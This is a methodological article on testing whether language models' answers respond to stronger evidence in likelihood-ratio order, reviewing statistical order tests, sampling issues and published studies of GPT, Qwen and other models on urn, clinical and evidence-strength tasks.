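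Dardanoni and Forcina offer a safe cut-off that allows for the worst case, which for Model B's table is 5.14, and a local cut-off calculated from the fitted shares. The choice can change the result, as it did for their table of the occupations of 3,488 British men against those of their fathers. The table satisfied first-order dominance but not quite the MLR order. Its statistic was 9.39, so the MLR order was rejected under the local cut-off of 9.31 but not under the safe one of 37.07. The test rarely detects a violation with the safe cut-off, but with the local one it rejects true orderings too often. In their simulations, it did so at about 1.9 times the intended rate with 200 observations and 1.5 times with 4,000.

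### Corn yields and auction bids

Roosen and Hennessy published their test as an Iowa State University working paper in February 2003 and in a journal in 2004. They used the same odds ratios but dropped the assumption that the rows are independent samples, which fails when, for example, the same people bid in successive rounds of an auction. Their null hypothesis was that the ordering holds, so they rejected the ordering only if the data gave enough evidence against it.

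The corn data came from 600 plots at four Iowa sites between 1987 and 1991, with 60 plots at each of ten nitrogen rates. Roosen and Hennessy sorted the yields into five intervals and compared each rate with the next. They could not reject, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that more nitrogen moves yields up in MLR order in any of the nine comparisons. That result could have come from having too little data, but they also tested the reverse hypothesis, that more nitrogen moves yields *down*, and rejected it in seven of the nine. The direction remains unsettled for the other two comparisons, from 125 to 150 pounds per acre and from 250 to 300.

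A test with little power rarely rejects, as the auction data illustrate. In groups of 15, people bid to swap an ordinary meat sandwich for one screened for bacteria, over ten rounds with a price announced after each. Roosen and Hennessy compared successive rounds in both directions, 36 tests in all, and rejected the hypothesis only twice, at the 10 per cent level. They took the two rejections as signs that prices shifted bids upwards early on. But 36 tests at that level can produce three or four false rejections on average, so both may be due to chance.

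### Which hypothesis must the data overturn?

Beare and Shi (2019), in *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering*, try to reject the ordering, as Roosen and Hennessy do, but their test is for continuous outcomes. A language model can pass either test simply because the experimenter collected few answers. Beare and Shi point out that older tests for continuous data make this problem worse, because their cut-offs are calculated as if the two distributions were identical, so they reject too rarely when the distributions differ. Beare and Shi instead calculate the cut-off by resampling the data, which sometimes greatly improved the detection of violations in simulations with moderately sized samples.

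Other tests take as their null hypothesis that the state makes no difference, with the ordering as the alternative. Carolan and Tebbs (2005), in *Nonparametric tests for and against likelihood ratio ordering in the two-sample problem*, provide one test of this kind and one whose null hypothesis is the ordering itself. *Phi-divergence statistics for the likelihood ratio order* (2014) develops a family of statistics for testing no difference against the ordering in tables with several rows. A test designed to detect one particular pattern is more sensitive to it. Dardanoni and Forcina reanalysed data on 417 ulcer patients, classified by the severity of their operation and of their side effects. An ordinary test for any association gave a statistic of 10.88, below its 5 per cent cut-off of 12.59. The test with the MLR order as its alternative gave 8.75, above even the safe cut-off of 8.41.

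Rejecting "no difference" does not establish the ordering. Colombi and Forcina (2014), in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables*, discuss a trial in which patients with a brain haemorrhage received a drug or a placebo, and their outcomes were graded in five categories from death to good recovery. Two of the four odds ratios, 0.68 and 0.91, are below 1 and so go against the ordering, yet a standard test rejects "no difference" in favour of it. Colombi and Forcina allow three verdicts (no difference, ordered, and order violated) and let the analyst choose how strictly to check a table before calling it ordered. For the drug trial, the most lenient setting gives "ordered" and the stricter ones give "violated". A simpler method, based on the largest and smallest odds ratios, gives "no difference".

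To *establish* the ordering, an experimenter has to reject the hypothesis that it fails somewhere. Dardanoni and Forcina describe a simple test that divides each log odds ratio by its standard error and requires every result to exceed 1.645. The Bayesian in the two-draw urn example would usually pass with 100 answers per urn. The expected counts are 49, 42 and 9 with the low urn and 16, 48 and 36 with the high one, so both odds ratios are 3.5, and their logs are 3.5 and 2.9 standard errors above zero. Dardanoni and Forcina warn that the test has very little power when the odds ratios are close to 1. This is partly an advantage when testing a language model, because a model that ignores the evidence will almost never pass.

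### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a model gives a lower answer 100 times and a higher one 70 times at one level of evidence, then 100 and 60 times at the next level. The odds of the higher answer fall from 0.70 to 0.60, an apparent violation of the ordering. The log odds fall by 0.15, but the standard error of that change is about 0.23. The 95 per cent interval for the change in log odds therefore runs from a fall of 0.60 to a rise of 0.29, so these answers don't settle whether the odds rise or fall.

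If 0.70 and 0.60 were the true odds, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect the fall in only 17 per cent of experiments of this size. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 13 times as many answers, or 4,400, counting only the two answers in question. Model B's violation is slightly larger, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 2,400 answers per urn, or 3,700 with the safe cut-off.

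A lenient test can give the wrong answer even with a large sample. Colombi and Forcina simulated tables of 10,000 observations with three log odds ratios of 0.15 and one of −0.15. Their test classified 69 per cent of these tables as ordered at its most lenient setting and 9 per cent at a stricter one.

Bayes factors are another way to report results that are neither a clear pass nor a clear failure. Paroli and Consonni (2018), in *Objective Bayesian Comparison of Order-Constrained Models in Contingency Tables*, use them for outcomes with two categories, and *Bayesian inference through encompassing priors and importance sampling* (2012) covers the odds ratios needed here. They compare the probability that the true shares are in order before and after seeing the counts. For two states and three actions, the probability starts at one in six if all possible shares are equally likely. Model B's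 200 answers raise it to about 31 per cent, a Bayes factor of just under 2 in favour of the ordering, even though Model B violates it. With 2,400 answers per urn in the same proportions, the probability would fall to about 0.6 per cent, a factor of about 26 against the ordering.

### Answers that never occur

Language models often give the same answer every time, which leaves empty cells in the table of counts. The odds ratio is then zero, infinite or undefined, and the standard error formula divides by zero. Comparing only neighbouring actions can also miss a violation when cells are empty, as in the example of the chooser who never declined, so every pair of actions needs its own comparison.

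Some empty cells don't prevent a clear result. If a model answers "high" in all 100 samples at one level and "middle" in all 100 at the next, it has clearly moved the wrong way. Rare answers are harder to judge. An answer that never appears in 100 samples could still have a true probability of nearly 3 per cent, and we can't tell the order between two rare answers from so few samples.

A common way to handle zero counts is to add 0.5 to every cell, but this can create apparent violations. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of two levels. At the first it splits evenly between "low" and "middle", at the next it always says "middle", and it never says "high". After the adjustment, the odds of "high" against "middle" seem to halve, from 0.5 to 50.5 at the first level to 0.5 to 100.5 at the next. Someone comparing these odds by eye might treat the drop as evidence of a violation, but a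 proper test would not, because the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 2.

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in measuring how often models refuse harmful requests. It gives each prompt's refusal rate a prior distribution, so a prompt with no observed refusals has a range of plausible rates instead of an estimate of exactly zero. The same approach works with three or more possible answers. The paper also uses the remaining uncertainty to decide which prompt to sample next. In an MLR test, that would mean taking most of the samples for the closest comparisons.

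Merging neighbouring actions also removes empty cells, and Roosen and Hennessy chose their five yield intervals so that none would be empty. Merging cannot create a violation, because totals over neighbouring blocks keep the MLR order, but it can hide one. If we merge Model B's low bets with its refusals, the counts become 80 and 20 with the low urn and 60 and 40 with the high one, and Model B passes the test.

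### Repeated answers to one prompt

Repeated samples from one fixed prompt are independent observations of how a model responds to that exact text. They are a much weaker basis for conclusions about how it responds to evidence of that strength in general, because another wording might produce different answers. Reading token probabilities directly removes the sampling error for one prompt but does not show how the answers would vary with wording.

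Asking a model the same question again can add almost no information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that, under one way of asking, two answers from Gemma 4 26B to the same question were so similar that they were equivalent to 1.005 independent answers. Under another way of asking, two answers from Qwen3-8B were equivalent to 1.24.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. With n answers in total, m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt,

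effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter their users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set gave only about as much information as 1,716 independent responses. The published confidence intervals should therefore have been about 2.3 times as wide.

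The formula also implies that sampling one prompt repeatedly can never give the equivalent of more than 1/ρ independent answers, which is 5.8 at a correlation of 0.171. If that correlation held for the urn task, each urn would need at least 410 different prompts to get the equivalent of 2,400 independent answers. Using the same wordings in every state should reduce that number, because a wording that favours high bets throughout affects both rows alike.

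The experimenter can resample whole prompts instead of single answers, as the software package *evalci* (2026) does, and recalculate the odds ratios each time to see how much they vary. Each resampled unit should contain a scenario with all its paraphrases, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), and all its levels of evidence, so that the levels can still be compared within each scenario. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites about 50 units as the usual minimum for such standard errors, and says that with 11 to 20 units, a nominal 5 per cent test gives false alarms 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

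If the rows for the different coins in the drawn-state design are all weighted averages of the same answers, they are not independent. Resampling the answers and rebuilding all the rows together accounts for this dependence.

### Pooling different prompts

Using many prompts brings back the pooling problem that arose with the model that was sometimes cautious and sometimes bold. Suppose two types of prompt are equally common:

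| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, low state | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Type 1, high state | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Type 2, low state | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Type 2, high state | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average, low state | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Average, high state | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With type 1, the odds of "middle" against "low" rise from 0.11 to 0.25. With type 2, the odds of "high" against "middle" rise from 0.11 to 9. But in the average, the odds of "middle" against "low" fall from 1.11 to 0.38. This is because nearly all the "middle" answers come from type 2, where most are replaced by "high", while all the "low" answers come from type 1, where little changes.

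A larger sample does not help, because the average over the two types of prompt is itself out of order. With 100 answers per state, the log odds ratio is about three standard errors below zero, so an experimenter would confidently report a violation that does not occur in either type of prompt.

Pooling answers across types of prompt can also hide violations. Suppose that Model B's shares describe one type of prompt, and that on another type the shares of low bets, refusals and high bets move from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 in the low state to 0.20, 0.45 and 0.35 in the high state. Both types fail the test. On the first, refusals become less common relative to low bets, and on the second, high bets become less common relative to refusals. But if the pool contains equal numbers of each type, its shares move from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.30, 0.325 and 0.375, which passes the test.

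The remedy is to keep a separate table for each type of prompt, impose the ordering within each table and add up the test statistics. This needs enough answers in every table, and the experimenter has to know which prompts belong together. A regression that adjusts for each prompt would need less data, and *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian regression models for evaluations with ordered scores and little data. But the most common regression for ordered answers, the proportional odds model, cannot test the MLR order. For any prompt and any two levels of evidence, its fitted shares are always in MLR order in one direction or the other, so it would hide Model B's violation.

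## What do tests with known payoffs add, and how have language models done on them?

Bhatt's test does not specify the payoffs, which is one reason so many different choosers pass it. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can use them to check NIAS, the condition that a chooser could not have earned more by switching to another action every time it took a given one. Some choosers that pass the MLR test fail this check.

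Suppose a model faces the two-draw urns with a fair coin and the original stakes, so a correct bet wins 1, a wrong bet loses 2 and declining pays nothing. It bets low after no red balls, bets high after one or two, and never declines. High bets make up 0.51 of its choices with the low urn and 0.84 with the high one, so the data are in MLR order. With an even prior, its earnings are:

| | Share of all rounds, low urn | Share of all rounds, high urn | Payoff per round | Payoff if it had declined |
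|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bets | 0.245 | 0.080 | 0.245 − 2 × 0.080 = 0.085 | 0 |
| High bets | 0.255 | 0.420 | 0.420 − 2 × 0.255 = −0.090 | 0 |

The high bets lose on average, and the model would have done better to decline them all, so its choices violate NIAS. The MLR test cannot detect this, because the same choices would be right for a Bayesian who loses only 1 on a wrong bet.

The NIAS sums also include the prior, so with known payoffs they can reveal base-rate neglect. In the factory where machine A makes 1 per cent of the items, a chooser who names A after every defect is right on about 5 items in 10,000 and wrong on about 297. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the chooser should have named B. When the payoffs were unknown, we had to compare two factories to detect this error.

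A model that always declines still satisfies NIAS, because betting on the same urn in every round would lose an average of 0.5. An experimenter who knows both the payoffs and the evidence can apply a stricter test by comparing the model's earnings with a Bayesian's. At these stakes, a Bayesian who used both draws would earn 0.175 per round, while the model in the table earns −0.005 and the one that always declines earns zero.

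Experimenters can be less sure that they know the payoffs when the subject is a language model. A person in a laboratory can take the winnings home, but a model only receives a sentence about them. If training has made the model averse to wrong answers, it may act as though a wrong bet loses 5 when the stated loss is 2. A model that updates correctly could then fail NIAS because it did not adopt the stated payoffs.

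### From one reward to every reward

Some rewards reveal more about a chooser's beliefs than others. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a choice between two cages, A and B, a chooser with the wrong beliefs can still choose perfectly under one reward, but not under every reward.

A Bayesian names A when the odds of A are at least L/G, where L is the loss from wrongly naming A and G is the gain from correctly naming it. This is equivalent to a probability of at least L/(L + G). When L and G are equal, the probability threshold is one half, so any chooser whose belief falls on the same side of one half as the Bayesian's will make the same choice.

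A chooser who gives both the prior and the evidence 30 per cent of their proper weight meets this requirement. When the true odds of A are 9 to 1, this chooser's odds are 9 to the power 0.3, or about 1.9 to 1. It gives A a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.90, but it still names A, as it should. Now suppose that naming A gains 1 if correct and loses 3 if wrong, so a chooser should name A only when its probability is above 0.75. The Bayesian still names A and gains an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The under-reacting chooser names B, and would keep naming B until the true probability of A reached about 0.975.

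The general argument works in the same way. If a chooser's probability differs from the Bayesian's after some evidence, there are stakes whose threshold lies between the two. At those stakes the two choose differently, and the chooser earns less on average. A chooser who is optimal at all stakes must therefore have the Bayesian's probability after every piece of evidence, and must not choose at random either, except when indifferent. (The proof by Mu and colleagues puts the threshold exactly at the Bayesian's probability and then lowers the prior slightly, which has the same effect.)

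An experimenter can try only so many stakes, and each one shows only whether the belief is above or below a threshold. Nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 would locate a consistent chooser's belief to within a tenth. The *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, a payment scheme from the 1960s, covers all the thresholds with a single question. The chooser reports a number P between 0 and 1, and the experimenter then draws a random number U from the same range. If U is below P, the chooser wins a prize if the cage was A. Otherwise the chooser wins the prize with probability U. Reporting P therefore means preferring a bet on A to every lottery with a chance below P, and preferring every lottery with a better chance to a bet on A. For a chooser whose probability for A is b, the chance of winning is

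(1 − P²)/2 + P × b

which is highest when P equals b.

All this assumes that the chooser's beliefs stay the same when the stakes change. They may not, because a chooser that controls how closely it examines the evidence may examine it more closely when there is more to win.

### Does attention go where it pays?

Caplin and Dean published a condition for this case in 2015. It applies to a chooser who faces several payoff schemes and decides in each how much to find out, at some cost that the observer does not know. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) restate it as a sum over cycles. Let J(α, u) be the highest average payoff available to someone with information structure α under payoffs u, and suppose that the chooser used α₁ under u₁, α₂ under u₂ and so on. For every cycle of schemes from 1 to m,

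J(α₁, u₁) + J(α₂, u₂) + … + J(αₘ, uₘ) ≥ J(α₂, u₁) + J(α₃, u₂) + … + J(α₁, uₘ)

This is *no improving attention cycles* (NIAC), which some papers call no improving action cycles. The right-hand side pairs each scheme with the information that the chooser gathered for the next one. The inequality means that no such reshuffle could have raised total earnings. A reshuffle uses the same information structures, so the total cost of attention is unchanged and cancels. If a reshuffle did raise earnings, the chooser must have picked the wrong amount of attention in at least one scheme.

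For example, suppose a model has to identify an urn, for 1 point in one scheme and 10 points in another. It is right 90 per cent of the time for 1 point and 60 per cent of the time for 10. NIAS holds in both schemes, because the model is right more often than not whichever urn it names. But NIAC fails, because the model earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.9 points, and swapping the two accuracies would give 0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6.

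No single cost for the extra accuracy can explain the model's choices. The model acquired it in the small scheme, where it was worth 0.3 points, so if that was the right choice, the extra accuracy cost at most 0.3. The model did without it in the large scheme, where it would have been worth 3 points, so if that was the right choice, it cost at least 3. Had the model been 60 per cent accurate for 1 point and 90 per cent accurate for 10, any cost between 0.3 and 3 points would have explained its choices. When the payoffs are known, such an explanation exists if and only if the choices satisfy both NIAS and NIAC.

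A model that does not respond to the stakes also passes NIAC, because swapping identical information structures changes nothing. To show that attention depends on the stakes, an experimenter has to find that accuracy rises with them.

The condition also depends on knowing the size of the payoffs. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy study a looser version that lets each scheme's payoffs have their own scale. Under that version, the failure in the example disappears if a point in the small scheme is worth at least ten times as much to the model as a point in the large one. This is unlikely for a person collecting cash, but harder to rule out for a language model whose prompt describes the payoffs only as "points".

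### Payoffs estimated from the same choices

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied NIAS and NIAC to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* and concluded that language model agents act as "rationally bounded Bayesian agents". The paper covers two quite different kinds of agent.

In the first kind, the language model acts only as a sensor. It reads a text, such as a customer's conversation with a help desk, and answers a short list of questions about it. A separate program, the Bayesian engine, has a prior and a table of how probable each set of answers is in each state. It applies Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If the table is accurate, the agent satisfies NIAS under its programmed payoffs by design. A failure would suggest that the table misdescribes the language model's answers,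 but a pass is no evidence of how the language model itself updates, because the engine does the updating.

The second kind is an off-the-shelf model whose payoffs nobody has set. Jain and Krishnamurthy search for payoffs and attention costs that satisfy both conditions. Many sets of payoffs may satisfy them, so they select one by maximising the margin by which the inequalities hold. Another of their methods fixes the margins in advance and looks for the solution with the smallest total payoffs.

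One example uses a Llama-based agent that sorts texts into six levels of hate speech. The payoffs estimated from 200 pairs of true and chosen levels were highest at or near the correct level, and highest of all for correctly identifying the most toxic texts. The paper's introduction calls this classifier an off-the-shelf model, but the section the paper refers to for its construction describes agents that update through the Bayesian engine, so it is unclear how much of the updating was built in.

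The other example is clearer, and uses GPT-4o-mini on Amazon product reviews. The state is whether a product is good or bad, where bad means an average rating below 3.3 stars. The model answered yes or no to whether each review praised the product's durability, whether the product met the reviewer's expectations, and whether the reviewer would recommend it. The eight possible combinations of answers are the actions. Jain and Krishnamurthy grouped the reviews by star rating, from one to five, and treated each group as an environment. In the one-star environment, the estimated payoffs were almost the same for good and bad products, and the difference grew as the rating increased.

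Sorting by stars changes the texts the model receives, but not what it gains from a right answer. NIAC applies to a chooser who could have acquired the same information under any scheme, and a model reading one-star reviews cannot see the information in five-star ones. The actions are also odd for this purpose, because a model that reports that one angry customer would not recommend a product has answered its question correctly even if the product is good. The nearly equal payoffs in the one-star environment may mean only that angry reviews of good and bad products read alike.

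A more basic difficulty is that the payoffs come from the same choices they are meant to explain. The quadratic scoring rule, which satisfies NIAS for almost any data, can be extended to satisfy NIAC too. In each environment, we build the payoffs from that environment's own posteriors. A chooser with posterior γ can earn at most Σ γ(r)², and earns exactly that in its own environment. We set the cost of attention in each environment equal to the average of this maximum. The chooser then nets zero in every environment and would net zero or less by using another environment's information, so both conditions hold whatever the data were.

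They hold with a positive margin whenever every action occurs in each environment and no two posteriors are exactly equal, which is nearly certain with estimated shares. A positive margin is therefore weak evidence. Its size is not informative on its own either, because multiplying all the payoffs and costs by ten multiplies the margins by ten.

In the review example, the method can adjust 16 payoffs and one cost in each of the five environments, or 85 numbers in all, but the choice data contain only 70 independent shares. The estimated payoffs are therefore best read as a summary of which answers the model gave for which products.

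An experimenter could turn this into a real test by stating the payoffs in the prompt and varying them, or by estimating payoffs from some environments and checking whether the same payoffs explain the choices in others.

### People and ChatGPT on the same urns

Mu and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks where the prior, the evidence and the rewards were fixed in advance. They reanalysed experiments with people and gave the same trials to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models from 2022 to 2024.

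The first task comes from Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether. Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. A ten-sided die selects the cage, and the probability of selecting cage A is 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7. The experimenter draws six balls with replacement, and the subject names the more likely cage. In the comparison data, 79 students at the University of Wisconsin earned $20 for each right answer in three randomly selected trials.

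The second task is by Charles Holt and Angela Smith. One cup contains two light balls and one dark ball, the other contains one light and two dark, and subjects see up to four draws. The 22 subjects at the University of Virginia reported a probability under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism instead of naming a cup.

Mu and colleagues matched each human subject with a simulated one that received the same trials, and set the simulated subjects' temperatures at different values from 0.01 to 1.2. The models could write out their reasoning. The main measure, *decision efficiency*, is the chance of picking the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's chance of doing so. For the second task, the researchers counted a reported probability above one half as a choice of the first cup.

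| Decision efficiency, per cent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the cage | 84.9 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Reporting a probability | 75.0 | 93.0 | 99.4 | 96.0 |

A limited check of the later model o1 put its efficiency close to 100 per cent.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because even a perfect Bayesian often names the wrong cage. If the four priors are equally common, the binomial formula gives the Bayesian a 70 per cent chance of being right in the first task. A coin toss is right half the time, so its efficiency is 71 per cent. Someone who named the cage favoured by the die and ignored the balls would score 92 per cent, and someone who went by the balls alone would score 95 per cent. GPT-4 and the students therefore did only slightly better than someone who ignores the prior, and GPT-3.5 did worse than either shortcut.

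GPT-3.5's written answers help explain its score. Mu and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, grade 500 responses from each version, and checked a sample by hand.

| Share of responses, per cent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the prior | 82.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Miscalculated the likelihood of the draws | 70.0 | 67.8 | 13.6 |
| Wrong posterior | 98.4 | 72.0 | 21.8 |
| Final choice contradicted the reasoning | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
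| Final choice differed from the Bayesian's | 35.2 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-3.5 usually relied on the balls alone, but it miscalculated what they implied, so it did not reach the 95 per cent that this shortcut can earn. GPT-4 illustrates the argument about rewards. It got the posterior wrong in 72 per cent of its responses but made the wrong choice in only 14 per cent, because with equal stakes its estimate only had to fall on the correct side of one half.

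### What weights did they give to the prior and the evidence?

To estimate beliefs from choices, Mu and colleagues used Grether's formula with an added constant and random noise. In an older group of 221 Californian students who did the cage task, the estimated weights were 2.38 on the evidence and 1.86 on the prior, compared with 1 on each for a Bayesian. A model that divided the students into three types fitted the data better. About half the students put far more weight on the evidence (3.43) than on the prior (1.58). The weights of the other two types could not be distinguished from a Bayesian's, but one type made much noisier choices. That type had an efficiency of 82 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the students who overweighted the evidence. Ranking people by earnings would therefore place someone with biased beliefs who chooses consistently above someone with the right beliefs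 who chooses erratically.

The paper uses graphs and descriptions to show how much weight the models gave the prior and the evidence. GPT-3.5 relied heavily on the evidence. An earlier version, which Mu and colleagues posted in April 2025, gives more detail on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 gave the prior more weight than the evidence when it named a cage, but less when it reported a probability. GPT-4o gave the two nearly equal weight in both tasks.

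Only the ratio of the weights is informative in the cage task. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best-fitting weights were both close to zero. Taken literally, these weights describe a chooser whose probability hardly moves from one half but who acts very reliably on tiny differences. For GPT-4o, Mu and colleagues also tried a model with both weights fixed at 1 and more random choice, and could not reject it. The formula can in principle separate weak beliefs from noisy choices, but these choices did not show which description was right, even with known payoffs.

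The reported probabilities are better evidence. The true posterior explained 0.7 per cent of the variation in GPT-3.5's reports, 42 per cent in GPT-4's, 64 per cent in people's and 88 per cent in GPT-4o's. GPT-3.5's average report did not rise consistently with the prior or the likelihood ratio. Doing so is a more basic requirement than weighting them correctly. Mu and colleagues classed 45 per cent of the simulated GPT-4o subjects as Bayesians with almost no noise. The rest were noisier, with an average temperature of 0.75, about twice that of the first group.

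Decision efficiency makes little use of this information, because it depends only on which side of one half a report falls. Under the payment rule in the prompt, any inaccuracy lowers the chance of winning, and the formula for that chance puts the loss at (b − P)²/2 when a model reports P and the true probability is b. A model that reports 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9 loses 4.5 percentage points, or $45 in expected winnings from the $1,000 prize, but its decision efficiency is unaffected.

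Both tasks are textbook exercises that state every number, so the models may have been following a familiar method. Mu and colleagues replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish. Accuracy changed from 63 to 69 per cent for GPT-3.5, from 85 to 83 for GPT-4 and from 94 to 92 for GPT-4o. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with 100 trials per model, only a large effect would have been. The new wording kept the numbers, so it did not test whether a model can judge the strength of evidence when no probabilities are stated.

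The researchers never varied the stakes for naming a cage, so the case that GPT-4o would choose well under any reward rests on the probabilities it reported and assumes that it would act on them. It did not always act on them. In one response it calculated the probability of cage A as 2612736/4200459, or about 0.62, and then named cage B. A person graded 50 of its responses and found that 14 per cent ended in a choice that contradicted its own calculation, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-4. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o leaving its results as long, exact fractions and then comparing them wrongly.

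## Do language models respond more strongly to stronger evidence?

The urn and cage tasks gave every probability in the prompt, so a model could calculate its answer. In several studies from 2026, models had to judge the strength of the evidence for themselves, from breathing rates, witness statements or everyday sentences. On average, their estimates and verdicts moved further when the evidence was stronger. None of these studies tested whether the models' choices followed MLR order, which choices can violate even when their average rises steadily.

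### Three strengths of medical evidence

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used hospital records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went onto a ventilator. At up to four points in each patient's first day, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, estimated the patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours.

Zeng and Zhang then used 4,545 pairs of consecutive assessments. They kept the earlier readings and the model's earlier estimate fixed, and replaced the new readings with invented ones of three strengths. Worsening readings raised the breathing rate by 4, 8 or 14 breaths a minute, lowered blood oxygen saturation by 2, 4 or 7 percentage points, and raised the flow of extra oxygen by 1, 2 or 4 litres a minute. Improving readings did the reverse.

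| Average change in estimated risk, percentage points | Subtle | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening readings | +16.4 | +30.9 | +45.2 |
| Improving readings | −11.7 | −18.7 | −25.6 |

The model was responding to the readings, not just to extra text. When the prompt repeated the old readings, the estimate stayed the same in 97 per cent of cases.

The order also held for nearly every patient. In 99.93 per cent of worsening cases and 97.58 per cent of improving ones, the estimate changed at least as much at each strength as at the one below. However, this measure ignores the direction of the change and counts ties as successes, so an estimate that started at zero and stayed there would qualify. At one of the three strengths, improving readings lowered the estimate in only 86.8 per cent of cases, so at least 10.7 per cent of improving cases counted as successes even though the estimate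 did not fall at every strength.

Zeng and Zhang turned sampling off, so they had one stated probability for each prompt and could not compare the odds of different answers. Most of these cases would pass the MLR test, which only checks that no answer moves the wrong way when the answers are fixed. A fuller test would need repeated answers to each prompt with sampling on, either as probabilities sorted into bands of risk or as choices between routine care, close monitoring and ventilation.

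Responding in the right order did not make the estimates accurate. If we pick one assessment of a patient who would soon need a ventilator and one of a patient who would not, the chance that the model gave the first a higher estimate was about 54.5 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. (Zeng and Zhang had matched the two groups by age, sex and hospital unit, which removed some of the easiest clues.)

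### Bad news against good news

Worsening readings moved the estimate further than improving ones, by 4.8 points for subtle evidence, 12.1 for moderate and 19.7 for strong. Some of this difference arises because an estimate of 20 per cent can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the most the estimate could have moved in that direction. After this adjustment, improving readings had a slightly larger effect for subtle evidence, by 0.03, but worsening readings still had a larger effect for moderate and strong evidence, by 0.06 and 0.16.

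The correction makes a Bayesian whose estimate is below 50 per cent appear to respond more to good news than to equally strong bad news. For example, if the estimate is 20 per cent, evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 raises it to 50 per cent, which uses 38 per cent of the room above it. Evidence that divides the odds by 4 lowers it to 5.9 per cent, which uses 71 per cent of the room below it. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern in the cases with the lowest previous estimates, where strong worsening readings used 0.32 more of the available room than strong improving ones.

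The readings may account for part of this asymmetry. A 7-point fall and a 7-point rise in oxygen saturation need not have equal and opposite likelihood ratios. A patient's saturation can't rise 7 points from 97 per cent, and Zeng and Zhang kept the invented readings within physiological limits. The asymmetry doesn't affect the MLR test, which depends on the order of responses, not their size.

### When only the prior changes

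In a second experiment with Qwen3-8B, Zeng and Zhang kept the current readings fixed and set the number that the prompt gave as the model's previous estimate to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. The new estimate rose by an average of about 3 percentage points for each 10-point increase in this number, and by 26 points across the full range.

Individual cases were much less orderly than this average suggests. Only 70.4 per cent of 4,574 assessments had new estimates that never fell from one level to the next. The figure was 75.0 per cent in a repeat of the experiment with other patients, where the model estimated the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

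A Bayesian could reasonably ignore the previous estimate if the current readings already contained all the information it was based on. Doing so would produce ties, which count as successes here, so at least a quarter of the cases in each group included a real fall. Part of the gap between 70 per cent and the figures of 98 per cent or more for evidence strength comes from the design, because five levels give four chances of a fall while three give only two, and because the evidence experiment measured the size of each change but not its direction.

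Neither experiment tested any other model. Zeng and Zhang ran seven more, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families, but only on the unaltered records. They compared estimates made with and without the model's previous assessment in the prompt. Including it increased the average error of each of the eight models by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

### Facts and hearsay

Jhang used everyday sentences labelled for direction but not for strength, and asked for the probability of each hypothesis with and without such a sentence, in separate conversations. On average, the probability moved in the labelled direction in all 15 set-ups.

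The labels alone do not test whether stronger evidence has more effect, but the wording adds a rough grade. Hearing a claim from someone is normally weaker evidence than learning that it is true. We can therefore order the prompts for each hypothesis from a fact against it, through a report against it, no sentence and a report for it, to a fact for it. Jhang gives the average changes for seven of the set-ups, along with the share of sentences after which the probability moved against the label:

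| | Fact against | Report against | Report for | Fact for | Wrong direction, facts | Wrong direction, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −21.3 | −18.3 | +15.0 | +15.9 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | −25.6 | −25.7 | +4.7 | +14.4 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +23.3 | +25.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +16.1 | +17.8 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +24.0 | +25.4 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
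| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −26.4 | −19.6 | +25.5 | +26.9 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −28.7 | −23.5 | +24.9 | +27.9 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

The averages rise at every step for six of the seven models. The exception is OLMo-2-7B, for which a report against the hypothesis had 0.1 points more effect than a fact.

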